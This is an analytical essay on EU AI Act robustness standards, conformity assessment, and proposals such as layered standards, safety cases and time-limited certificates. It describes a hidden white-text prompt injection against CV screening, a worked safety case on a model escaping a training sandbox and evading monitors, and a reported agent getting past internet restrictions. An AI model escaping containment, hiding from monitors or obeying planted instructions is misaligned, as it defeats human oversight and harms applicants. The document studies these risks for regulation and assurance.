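Article 13 is mainly about deployers, the organisations that use a system, which in hiring means the employer. A provider could give employers a chart of Shapley values for each applicant and argue that this makes the output interpretable. Article 13 doesn't specify which of the two conventions the provider must use, although they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the system uses a protected trait. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role, but it doesn't specify how to measure clarity either.

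Providers must also state in the instructions for use the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested the system. For accuracy, they must name the metric as well. The law does not define a unit for the level of robustness they have to declare.

Article 15 sets two different requirements for robustness. "Appropriate" allows a provider to weigh robustness against other aims, such as accuracy, but "as resilient as possible", read literally, does not allow this. For some image classifiers, the literal reading would mean giving up a lot of accuracy to protect against attacks that never happen. A court would probably read the two requirements together, but a provider can't be sure how. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares these provisions with machine-learning research to help the people who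 write standards and benchmarks.

Article 15(2) of the Act addresses this problem by requiring the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. But it sets no deadline, and the wording "encourage, as appropriate" does not oblige anyone to produce a test.

Article 17 is easier to follow because it lists things an organisation must have, including a compliance strategy, procedures for testing before, during and after development, data management, incident reporting and a division of responsibilities. Where harmonised standards don't cover all the relevant requirements, the provider must also write down how it will comply. An assessor can check fairly easily whether that document exists.

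### Who may assess a system

Article 40 contains the presumption of conformity, and Article 43 sets out who carries out the assessment. Because the two interact, a missing standard can change which assessment procedure a provider has to follow.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Effect of missing standards |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has applied the standards in full | The provider must use a notified body |
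| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider | None |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the product law requires | Self-assessment may no longer be available |

For biometric systems, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a notified body to assess the system if harmonised standards don't exist, the provider has applied only part of them, or the Commission has published the relevant part with a restriction. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority does this instead.

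If the standards on logging and human oversight come out a year before the one on robustness, Article 43 is not explicit about whether a provider of face-recognition software that follows the first two can use self-assessment. For regulated products, it is explicit that the standards must cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. On a cautious reading, biometric providers need the same coverage, so they could not assess themselves until the last of the standards came out.

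Sending these systems to a notified body protects the public better than letting companies choose their own tests and judge the results. But the notified body has no standard either, so it must decide what level of robustness is appropriate, and two notified bodies may decide differently. Since a provider may normally choose any notified body, it could look for a lenient one.

A provider of hiring software assesses itself whether or not standards exist. The law lets the Commission extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

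Under the Omnibus's revised rules for products, a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. However, some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards, and those manufacturers must now also follow AI standards that cover every requirement. A toy maker that could assess an ordinary toy itself would therefore need outside assessment for a toy with a high-risk AI safety component, at least until the AI standards are complete.

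*Article 41* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission issue its own technical rules, called common specifications, as a substitute for standards. Following them gives the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. The Commission may do this only under certain conditions, for instance if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no standard is likely to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable time. It could probably make that case for robustness, but its officials would face the same disagreements about perturbations and thresholds as the standards committee, with fewer engineers to help them.

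### Fixed dates and one cited standard

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start dates depend on the availability of standards and other support. After the Commission confirmed that enough support was available, providers of systems in the listed uses would have had six months to comply, and makers of regulated products would have had a year. Without that confirmation, the duties would still have applied from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

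Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to drop the link and keep the two final dates. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place first. The earlier date applies to AI used in hiring, credit scoring and biometrics, and the later one to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Compared with the proposal, the change mostly gave companies certainty, because the duties could no longer begin early on a few months' notice. It gave them no extra time if the standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a November note for businesses, advises them not to plan for another extension.

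The European Parliament and Council admit in the Omnibus that delays in standards and in national authorities' preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also tell the Commission to have support in place "in due time", but the duties still apply if it fails to do so.

Systems already on the market are exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. For example, a provider that sells the first unit of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption rewards companies for launching early, and it may discourage them from improving an old system if the improvement would count as a significant change.

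CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286:2026, during this extra time, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. In early December no catalogue listed any of the committee's other standards as finished, so the Commission had no others to cite.

EN 18286 supports Article 17, on quality management, but it gives no presumption that a system is accurate or robust. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a clearer way to show conformity, "especially" with Article 17.

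The drafting behind that presumption is slightly untidy. Article 40(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, grants high-risk systems a presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. The Omnibus didn't add Article 17 to that rule, but it did add a paragraph to Article 40 that refers to a presumption for both sections. The Commission evidently considers quality management eligible, since it requested and cited the standard, and I would be surprised if a court disagreed.

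### What EN 18286 asks a provider to do

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that countries voted on, shows the general approach, though the final text may differ. It covers a provider's work from design to monitoring after sale. The provider identifies the legal requirements that apply, writes a strategy for meeting them, assigns responsibilities and makes sure its staff are competent. Other clauses cover data, suppliers, system changes, serious incidents and fault correction. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system may affect.

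The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO 9001's definition includes what customers expect. An employer's satisfaction with how quickly a tool screens job applicants, for example, would not count as quality under the draft's definition.

Two other definitions in the draft standard show how far it can help with robustness. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation also requires those requirements to be adequate for the intended purpose. Suppose a provider specifies that a change of page layout may cause at most 20% of recommended applicants to lose their recommendation, and a test finds that 15% do. The provider has verified its requirement, but it has validated the system only if 20% is an adequate limit for hiring, which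 can't be determined from the draft's definition.

The draft also defines a quality objective as a measurable goal, which the provider sets. If a company follows EN 18286, an authority inspecting it must presume that its quality system complies with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers, but the authority can still say that the company chose a poor goal.

### A CV-screening system without a robustness standard

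The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI. A hypothetical small company sells a system, built on another company's language model, that reads CVs in German and English and recommends applicants for interview. Legal 500 reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone doesn't prevent a high-risk classification, so the provider could not avoid the high-risk rules merely because a recruiter makes the final choice. The guidelines were still not final on 20 November 2026.

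**Perturbations.** The company starts with changes that should not affect a recommendation. It converts CVs from Word to PDF, switches from one column to two, adds typing errors, reorders sections and replaces job titles with synonyms. It also changes first names, since a name can suggest an applicant's sex or origin. To check that the system isn't ignoring the text, it removes a required qualification from some CVs and confirms that the recommendation changes.

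Some applicants will try to cheat, for example by adding white text on a white background that tells the language model to recommend them. Article 15(5) covers this sort of attack. Suppose the company tries ten wordings, nine never work, and one works on 40% of rejected CVs. The relevant success rate is 40% rather than the 4% average, because every applicant can use the successful wording once it circulates online.

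The company may leave out changes that can't occur, such as blurred scans if the system refuses scanned documents, but it should record why. If it later decides to accept scans, it has to test them.

**Metric.** The company tests 2,000 CVs, of which the system recommends 400. With a two-column layout, 60 of the 400 lose their recommendation and 60 others gain one. It could report any of three figures:

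| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all CVs recommended | 20% before and after |
| Recommendations that stay the same | 94% (1,880 of 2,000) |
| Recommended applicants who lose their recommendation | 15% (60 of 400) |

All three are correct. The first makes the system look perfectly robust, while the third shows that more than one in seven recommended applicants would lose an interview because of page layout. The third is clearly the most relevant to applicants' rights, but Article 15 does not require the company to choose it.

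Stability is also weak evidence that the recommendations are good. The company needs to measure accuracy, and for this the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide to Article 15, points to ISO/IEC TS 4213, which describes statistical metrics for classifiers. Someone still has to provide correct answers to compare the recommendations with. Past hiring decisions are easy to obtain, but they reflect the employer's prejudices. A panel of recruiters is probably better, though its members will sometimes disagree.

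**Threshold.** The company decides that at most 5% of recommended applicants may lose their recommendation. It justifies this limit by giving experienced recruiters the same CVs in both layouts and finding that they change their minds about 8%. This comparison is sensible, but it makes the system look better than it is. An applicant with an unusual layout will probably get a fair reading from most of ten employers if each uses its own recruiter, but she may lose all ten interviews if they all use the same software with the same settings.

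After the failed test, the company adds a step that turns every CV into plain text before the model reads it. Now only 16 of the 400 CVs (4%) lose their recommendation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 6.4%, so the company hasn't shown that the true rate is below its limit. It would need around 2,000 recommended CVs with the same 4% rate to bring the upper end just under 5%, and a small company may not have that many.

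The average can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose 80 of the 400 recommended applicants are not native speakers, and 8 of those 80 lose their recommendation, as do 8 of the other 320. The rates are 10% and 2.5%. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe performance for particular groups "when appropriate", which seems clearly to include hiring.

**Documentation.** Since no harmonised standard covers robustness, the technical documentation has to describe in detail what the company did instead. It should also contain the metrics, information about the test data, and dated and signed test reports. The company would be wise to record the 5% limit before running the test, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing the limit to fit the result. A small company may use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide under the Omnibus.

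A checklist can help the company remember everything. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has completed and recorded tests under difficult conditions. The company can tick that box with either the 15% or the 4% figure.

The language model's supplier may also change the model after the tests. Under Article 25, as amended, the company and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance that the company needs to comply. According to Legal 500, breaking this duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The agreement should at least require the supplier to give notice before replacing the model.

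The company then checks its own quality system and documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and can sell the product without first showing the tests to anyone outside the company.

An inspector could accept all the company's test results and still dispute that it had complied with the law. The company may have forgotten to test CVs that applicants had translated by machine, or it may have tested CVs from office workers and sold the tool to hospitals. The inspector might also think that 5% is too high, or that the company should have applied it to each group separately. If the company knew about the plain-text step but left it out to save a week's work, the inspector could argue that the system was not "as resilient as possible".

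Without a presumption of conformity for robustness, the company has to defend each of these choices itself. EN 18286 helps it show that it made them in an orderly way.

### Costs and the readiness of notified bodies

Nobody has measured the cost of complying yet because the duties for high-risk systems haven't begun, so the available evidence is forecasts and interviews. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

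Setting up a quality management system costs far more. A study for the Commission from the same year estimated €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that has none, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company with ten high-risk products could spread the initial cost and pay at most €33,000 for each. For a start-up with one product, the quality system might cost more than the product. The Omnibus's rule on proportionality should lower the cost for small firms, but it doesn't specify by how much.

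Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations about the planned standards. Providers expected to spend roughly €100,000 a year on compliance staff, along with a noticeable share of their managers' time, and to need about a year to implement a standard. The group was small and some of its members would benefit from lighter rules, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures. A year seems believable, though, for a company that has to change how it designs and tests a product. Even if the logging standard appears on its listed date in May 2027, companies will have only six months before the December deadline, and work on the robustness standard is further behind.

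The notified bodies aren't ready either. The European Parliament and Council say they set the new dates partly because national authorities and assessment frameworks were established late. To speed things up, they decided that for 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in those products, if they have been checked against certain requirements, including independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

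This arrangement does little to help biometrics companies. A company that sells face-recognition software for shops can't use a medical-device assessor under the temporary rule. It needs a body designated under the AI Act for that type of system, and its duties begin eight months before those for regulated products. The Omnibus created a list of codes for these designations, with separate entries for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, and others for technologies such as generative AI. The codes make it easier to see what a body may assess, but the body still needs people who know how to attack a face-recognition system.

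Without standards, biometric providers must use a notified body, and the notified bodies have no common test to apply. If designations of these bodies are slow, a provider with a good product might be unable to sell it while waiting for an assessment.

### Uncertainty and flexibility

When no standard test exists, companies face what lawyers tend to call legal uncertainty. A company can spend a year on tests and learn only afterwards that an authority would have preferred different ones. Large companies can pay for advice and survive a dispute, while a small one may decide not to enter the market. Authorities in different countries may also disagree about the same product, which harmonised standards are supposed to prevent.

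The same gaps also give engineers useful freedom. A CV-screening company can test the layouts, names and hidden text that matter in hiring instead of pixel noise. It can also add a test for a newly discovered attack the next day, without waiting for a committee. A premature standard could be worse than none, because companies that followed a bad test would still get a presumption of conformity.

The value of this freedom depends on who checks how companies use it. A notified body can at least ask a biometric provider why it chose a particular threshold, but nobody outside a hiring-software company checks its choices until an authority investigates or somebody complains. Rejected applicants rarely know that a page layout kept them from getting an interview. For hiring, I think the uncertainty for companies has received too much attention compared with the uncertainty for applicants, who can't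 tell what level of error a provider has accepted on their behalf.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The supplier of the language model in the CV example has had separate duties since August 2025. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model's use in making biological weapons. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026.

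No harmonised standard covers these duties, so providers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it with help from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

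The Code has less legal force than a cited standard. Providers may use it to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the European Parliament and Council state in the Omnibus that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity through an implementing act. The Commission therefore doesn't have to presume that a provider complies with the law, even if the provider has signed the Code and kept its commitments.

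The safety chapter describes a procedure but lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. A signatory identifies and evaluates its model's systemic risks, then decides whether they are acceptable using criteria it set in advance. It defines risk levels, based partly on what the model can do, and must explain how it will respond when a model reaches one. Two companies could get the same result on a test of biological knowledge and assign it to different risk levels.

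The chapter also calls for outside evaluators to test these models, with exceptions. For example, a company is exempt if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. This exemption is realistic given how few there are, but it means the shortage can excuse a company from outside testing.

The transparency chapter is the most useful part for the CV-screening company because it includes a standard form for describing a model. From the form, the company can learn what kinds of input the model accepts and how its developer intends people to use it, but not whether a CV's page layout will affect how the model reads it.

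### US laws that accept a framework as a defence

Some American states instead deal with the missing tests by offering companies a legal defence for following a recognised risk management framework. This defence is weaker than a presumption of conformity because the company usually has to prove it once the state has accused the company of breaking the law.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, requires developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also need a reasonable risk-management programme, and the law names the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for it. A company that discovers a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review has a defence if it corrects the violation and otherwise complies with one of those frameworks or an equivalent. In 2025 legislators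 postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to reconsider it, so companies have had to plan for possible changes to both the duties and the defence.

Texas's law, passed in 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly forbids certain intentional uses, such as developing AI to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it found the violation through testing or feedback, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

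The defence makes more sense in Texas than it would under Article 15 because the Texas law depends on intent. Evidence that a company looked for problems and corrected them is relevant to its intent, whatever its system's error rate. If the CV-screening company rejected qualified applicants in Texas because of their page layout, it probably wouldn't have violated this law, since it never meant to discriminate. In the EU, the same system could still violate Article 15, which requires robustness regardless of intent.

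Neither framework specifies when a company has done enough, so the attorney general and the courts will decide what counts as "substantial compliance". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is easier to show to a judge, but it concerns the company's management. A company that uses the certificate as a defence against a claim about a particular decision will still have to explain what went wrong with the system.

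## Proposed alternatives to a universal standard

The CV-screening company had to choose its own perturbations, metric and limit because no standard specified them. Some researchers think no single standard should specify them, because the acceptable amount of error depends on the use, tests soon go out of date, and developers optimise for any test they know in advance.

### The case against one standard for everything

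Bisconti and Galisai expect that a clinical tool and a rail system could share the same robustness tests but would need entirely different thresholds. That rules out a universal pass mark but still allows a universal way of measuring. A shared method matters most where the supplier doesn't know how its product will be used. The company behind the language model in the CV tool can't set a limit for hiring, but it could use the same method as its competitors to measure how often a change of layout alters the model's answers, and publish the result.

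Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, while standards take years to develop. The definition of recall, the method for calculating a confidence interval and the fields in a log will probably still be usable after today's benchmark questions have leaked into training data, so a standard could fix those parts and leave another body to replace the questions on a schedule. Examination boards reuse some old questions in new exams, which helps them tell whether the candidates or the questions have changed. Doing the same with AI models would require keeping the old questions secret, which has proved difficult.

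The objection about optimisation is harder to answer. Optimising for a test does no harm if the only way to pass is to have the property being tested. A company that adjusts its AES chip until it passes NIST's tests ends up with a chip that computes AES. AI models can more easily score well without having the property. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. A pass mark for monitorability would tempt developers to let graders see this reasoning. A standard could forbid training against the test, but an auditor would need to see the training code to check.

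Providers would still be tempted to optimise for a good score without a common test, because a provider that grades itself can also choose the test on which it scores best. The CV-screening company could truthfully report that its tool recommended the same share of applicants with either layout, without mentioning that some applicants lost their recommendation when the layout changed. If ten providers each report their most favourable figure, all ten look robust and an employer can't compare them. A common minimum requirement would make every provider report at least one prescribed figure and let them add others.

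A floor also protects careful companies from competitors that take fewer precautions. OpenAI argues that a developer of the most advanced models can lose ground if it holds back alone, whereas under shared rules each developer would know what its rivals had to do, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company has also called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

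The case against universal standards is strong for pass marks but much weaker for definitions, methods and reporting. Layered standards are meant to keep those last three universal.

### Layered standards: one requirement in a triage tool

In a layered system, the general standard sets the vocabulary and methods, and the standard for each sector adds its own targets at marked places that Bisconti and Galisai call hooks. In one of their examples, clinical triage, the sector standard would set a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent patients the tool flags) and a minimum specificity (the share of other patients it leaves unflagged). It would also require the tool's confidence estimates to be reliable across demographic groups. Bisconti and Galisai give no numbers, so those below are invented.

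Suppose a tool reads nurses' notes in an emergency department and flags urgent patients. Nurses in a hurry abbreviate, and the tool should still work when they do.

| Layer | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI Act | An "appropriate" level of robustness |
| General standard | List the expected changes to the notes, measure sensitivity and specificity with and without them, and report the uncertainty |
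| Clinical profile | Test typing errors, abbreviations and missing readings; sensitivity must stay at or above 94% and fall by at most two points |
| Repository of methods | A current program for inserting realistic abbreviations, with its known weaknesses |

A laboratory tests the tool on 1,000 urgent cases. The tool flags 960 from the original notes and 930 from the abbreviated ones. Its sensitivity falls from 96% to 93%, so it fails on both counts. In a department that sees 200 patients a day, 20 of them urgent, that drop would mean missing about four more urgent patients a week if nurses abbreviated every note. Doctors can debate whether four is too many, which is more useful than debating what "appropriate" means.

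Bisconti and Galisai also want the profile to state how common urgent cases are in the settings it covers. A tool with 94% sensitivity and 80% specificity would miss 3 urgent cases per 1,000 patients in a department where 5% of patients are urgent, and 12 in one where 20% are. About one flag in five would be correct in the first department and just over half in the second, so nurses in the first might soon start to ignore the flags.

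Tamponi and colleagues propose the repository as a way to deal with obsolescence. The European standards bodies would maintain it, and it would link each recommended method to the risks it addresses and to suitable benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments for testing under near-real conditions). Providers could propose new methods and describe how existing ones had worked. If a hospital found that triage tools fail on notes dictated to a machine, a test for that failure could be available within weeks. Until the standards bodies officially adopted the test, it would only be informational, and using it would give no presumption of conformity.

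Someone would have to vet the proposals, since a provider has a reason to submit tests on which its own product does well. Someone would also have to keep the collection current. Tamponi and colleagues observe that a similar catalogue run by the OECD is already out of date.

Layering also has gaps. A supplier of general-purpose models has no sector, so no profile would specify what it should achieve. Every sector also needs people who can write a profile, and the European committee already lacks experts for its general standards. Bisconti and Galisai add that a health authority and a digital authority might each assume the other was checking a given control. Neither paper reports a trial of layering. European aviation may provide one, since EASA plans to follow its general AI specifications with a proposal for particular fields.

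### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer writes it, and an assessor looks for flaws in it. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other safety-critical industries later adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models could use safety cases to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

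Suppose a developer wants to show that a model will not reach the internet unnoticed during reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks in a sandbox (a closed computing environment). A very short case, with invented figures, might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Where an assessor would attack |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to get out | It tried in 2 of 2,000 test episodes | It may have recognised the tests |
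| The sandbox holds | All 500 attempts by the previous model failed | The new model may be more skilful |
| A monitor catches any escape | It caught 95 of 100 planted escapes | Testers can plant only the kinds they have thought of |

The argument connecting these claims needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. If training runs to 10 million episodes and the model tries to escape in one of every 1,000, it will try 10,000 times. If 500 attempts have all failed, the success rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, so as many as 60 of the 10,000 attempts could succeed. If the monitor misses 5% of those, three escapes could go unnoticed. The developer's figures therefore don't support its conclusion. With 50,000 failed attempts instead of 500, the expected number of unnoticed escapes would be at most 0.03.

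Even that figure assumes the monitor is as good at catching successful escapes as planted ones. A model clever enough to escape may also be better at hiding. If the monitor missed half of the successful escapes, the figure would be 0.3, ten times as high. The assessor should also ask about escape routes the case omits. OpenAI recommends attacking every service a model can access during training, such as a stored copy of the internet. In September 2026, one of its agents found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

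Eight days after that incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover training methods, containment, monitoring, internal approvals and incident investigation, and include tamper-proof records of what agents did and limits on how often a model may recognise a test before the developer stops. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, each of several senior managers should be able to veto a run, and training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

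The writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a good list that would put the industry far ahead of current practice. But in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* he doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants developers to treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if they block it or the model gives up. That change would be easy to adopt and would improve the evidence, because counting only successful escapes would hide how often the model tries.

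Before OpenAI's post, Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance, had criticised earlier safety cases for AI on different grounds. They object that one case links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is enough. They also object that such cases concentrate on whether a finished model seems safe to deploy. Engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the argument. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection by starting with training, but they leave out deployment, and Feakins and colleagues also warn against splitting one case into separate cases for each stage.

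The point about design applies to the sandbox, where a cluster of computers with no internet connection is better evidence of containment than thousands of failed escape attempts. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training without live internet access as the responsible approach. It also reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The review may go to an internal advisory group, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

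An internal review can easily become what assurance specialists call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development. Both could be right, since a team that collects evidence from the start will probably still look less hard for reasons against the conclusion it has to argue for.

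### The first outside test of a safety case

An outside assessor has less reason than a developer to agree with the developer's conclusions about its own models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Apollo will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Transluce will get safety-case documents and judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

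This is close to a trial of the method, but OpenAI controls much of what the assessors see. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

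The scope of Apollo's assessment is already in dispute. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo's head of research accused OpenAI of reducing it to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If he is right, Apollo could hardly judge OpenAI's claim about internal use. The work should take four months, so the full results can't arrive before March 2027. They will be more informative if Apollo lists the claims it could not test, as it has promised to do.

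### Certificates that lapse

Feakins and colleagues stress that a developer should keep working on a safety case until it retires the system. A certificate, by contrast, rests on an assessment at one point in time. A time-limited certificate would expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the model, its data or its use changed enough to make the evidence out of date. Early expiry would be difficult to apply because different people notice different changes.

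| Change | Example for the triage tool | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A supplier replaces the underlying language model | The supplier, or a provider that keeps testing |
| Data | Many more very old patients arrive | The hospital, from its records |
| Use | Nurses start using the tool for telephone calls | Hospital staff, or someone who reads the logs |

If the hospital runs the model on its own computers, it can check whether anyone has replaced the model's files by using a checksum, a short code calculated from them. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the hospital could send it the same 500 notes every night. If random variation normally changes about five flags and 20 change one night, the model or its settings have almost certainly changed. This test would miss a change that affects only rare conditions that don't appear in the notes.

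Changes in the data are easy to see but hard to interpret. The hospital knows its patients' ages immediately, but it may learn that the tool missed an urgent case only when the patient gets worse. Changes of use are the least likely to be discovered, because the people who know about them would lose a certificate by reporting them. Bisconti and Galisai want tamper-resistant logs that record inputs, outputs and the model's version. An outside assessor would notice the telephone calls in those logs if the hospital could share the logs without exposing patients' records.

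The certificate also can't lapse with every change. If the supplier updates the model monthly and each assessment takes six weeks, the tool will never have a valid certificate after the first update. Bisconti and Galisai would divide the work into continuous monitoring, periodic tests and full reassessment, with a rule written in advance for when full reassessment is necessary. For the triage tool, the rule might require full reassessment whenever a new version's sensitivity is more than half a point below the certified version's. Change control plans for medical devices already use rules like this, but Bisconti and Galisai do not report a trial of their wider scheme.

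The proposals supply different ingredients of certification, so a regulator could combine them.

| Ingredient | Layered standards | Safety case | Time-limited certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Sector profile names it, if a sound measure exists | Developer chooses it for each claim | Comes from the underlying standard |
| Test method | General standard and repository | Developer chooses and defends it | Comes from the underlying standard |
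| Acceptance threshold | Sector profile | Developer proposes it, assessor judges it | Only for how much change is tolerable |
| Fixed object | Needs a separate rule | Defined in the case, which needs updating | Supplied |
| Competent independent assessor | Not supplied | Not supplied | Not supplied, and monitoring needs one too |

None of the three alternatives creates competent independent assessors. Safety cases need the most skilled assessors, because the assessor must judge an argument without a prescribed method or limit. The AI Assurance Levels could at least show readers how thorough an assessment was.

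### Standardising too early or too late

A standard can keep a weak method in use. In 2019 a committee could reasonably have prescribed projected gradient descent with fixed settings as the robustness test, and so approved defences of the kind that researchers circumvented a year later. Under EU law, companies that followed such a standard, if it had been cited, would keep their presumption of conformity until the standard was restricted or replaced. Laboratories accredited for the old test, and companies whose products passed it, would have reasons to resist a new one. In a related warning, Feakins and colleagues reject a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn arguments from safety cases into hard standards, because safety cases depend on fitting each argument to its context.

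Waiting also has a drawback, because companies need some measure in the meantime and will choose their own. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors in September 2026. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less clearly justified for a finding that a model deceives its users.

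OpenAI has since proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards at a series of capability thresholds. It would decide when a model has reached a threshold using perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text, alongside other tests. The first safety check would test how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen this check to favor itself, since monitorability fell sharply in GPT-6 Astra. But it hasn't specified the threshold or how a developer would pass, and whoever decides these could make the check easy. The developers may well decide them, since Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

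A public authority could prescribe the measurements before it sets the pass marks. It might require every developer to publish the same few figures for two years, let an outside body replace the test questions, and make the requirement expire unless the authority renews it. It would then have data from many systems when it set the pass marks, and a weak measure would lapse unless somebody argued for keeping it. But developers would probably start optimising for the figures as soon as they had to publish them.
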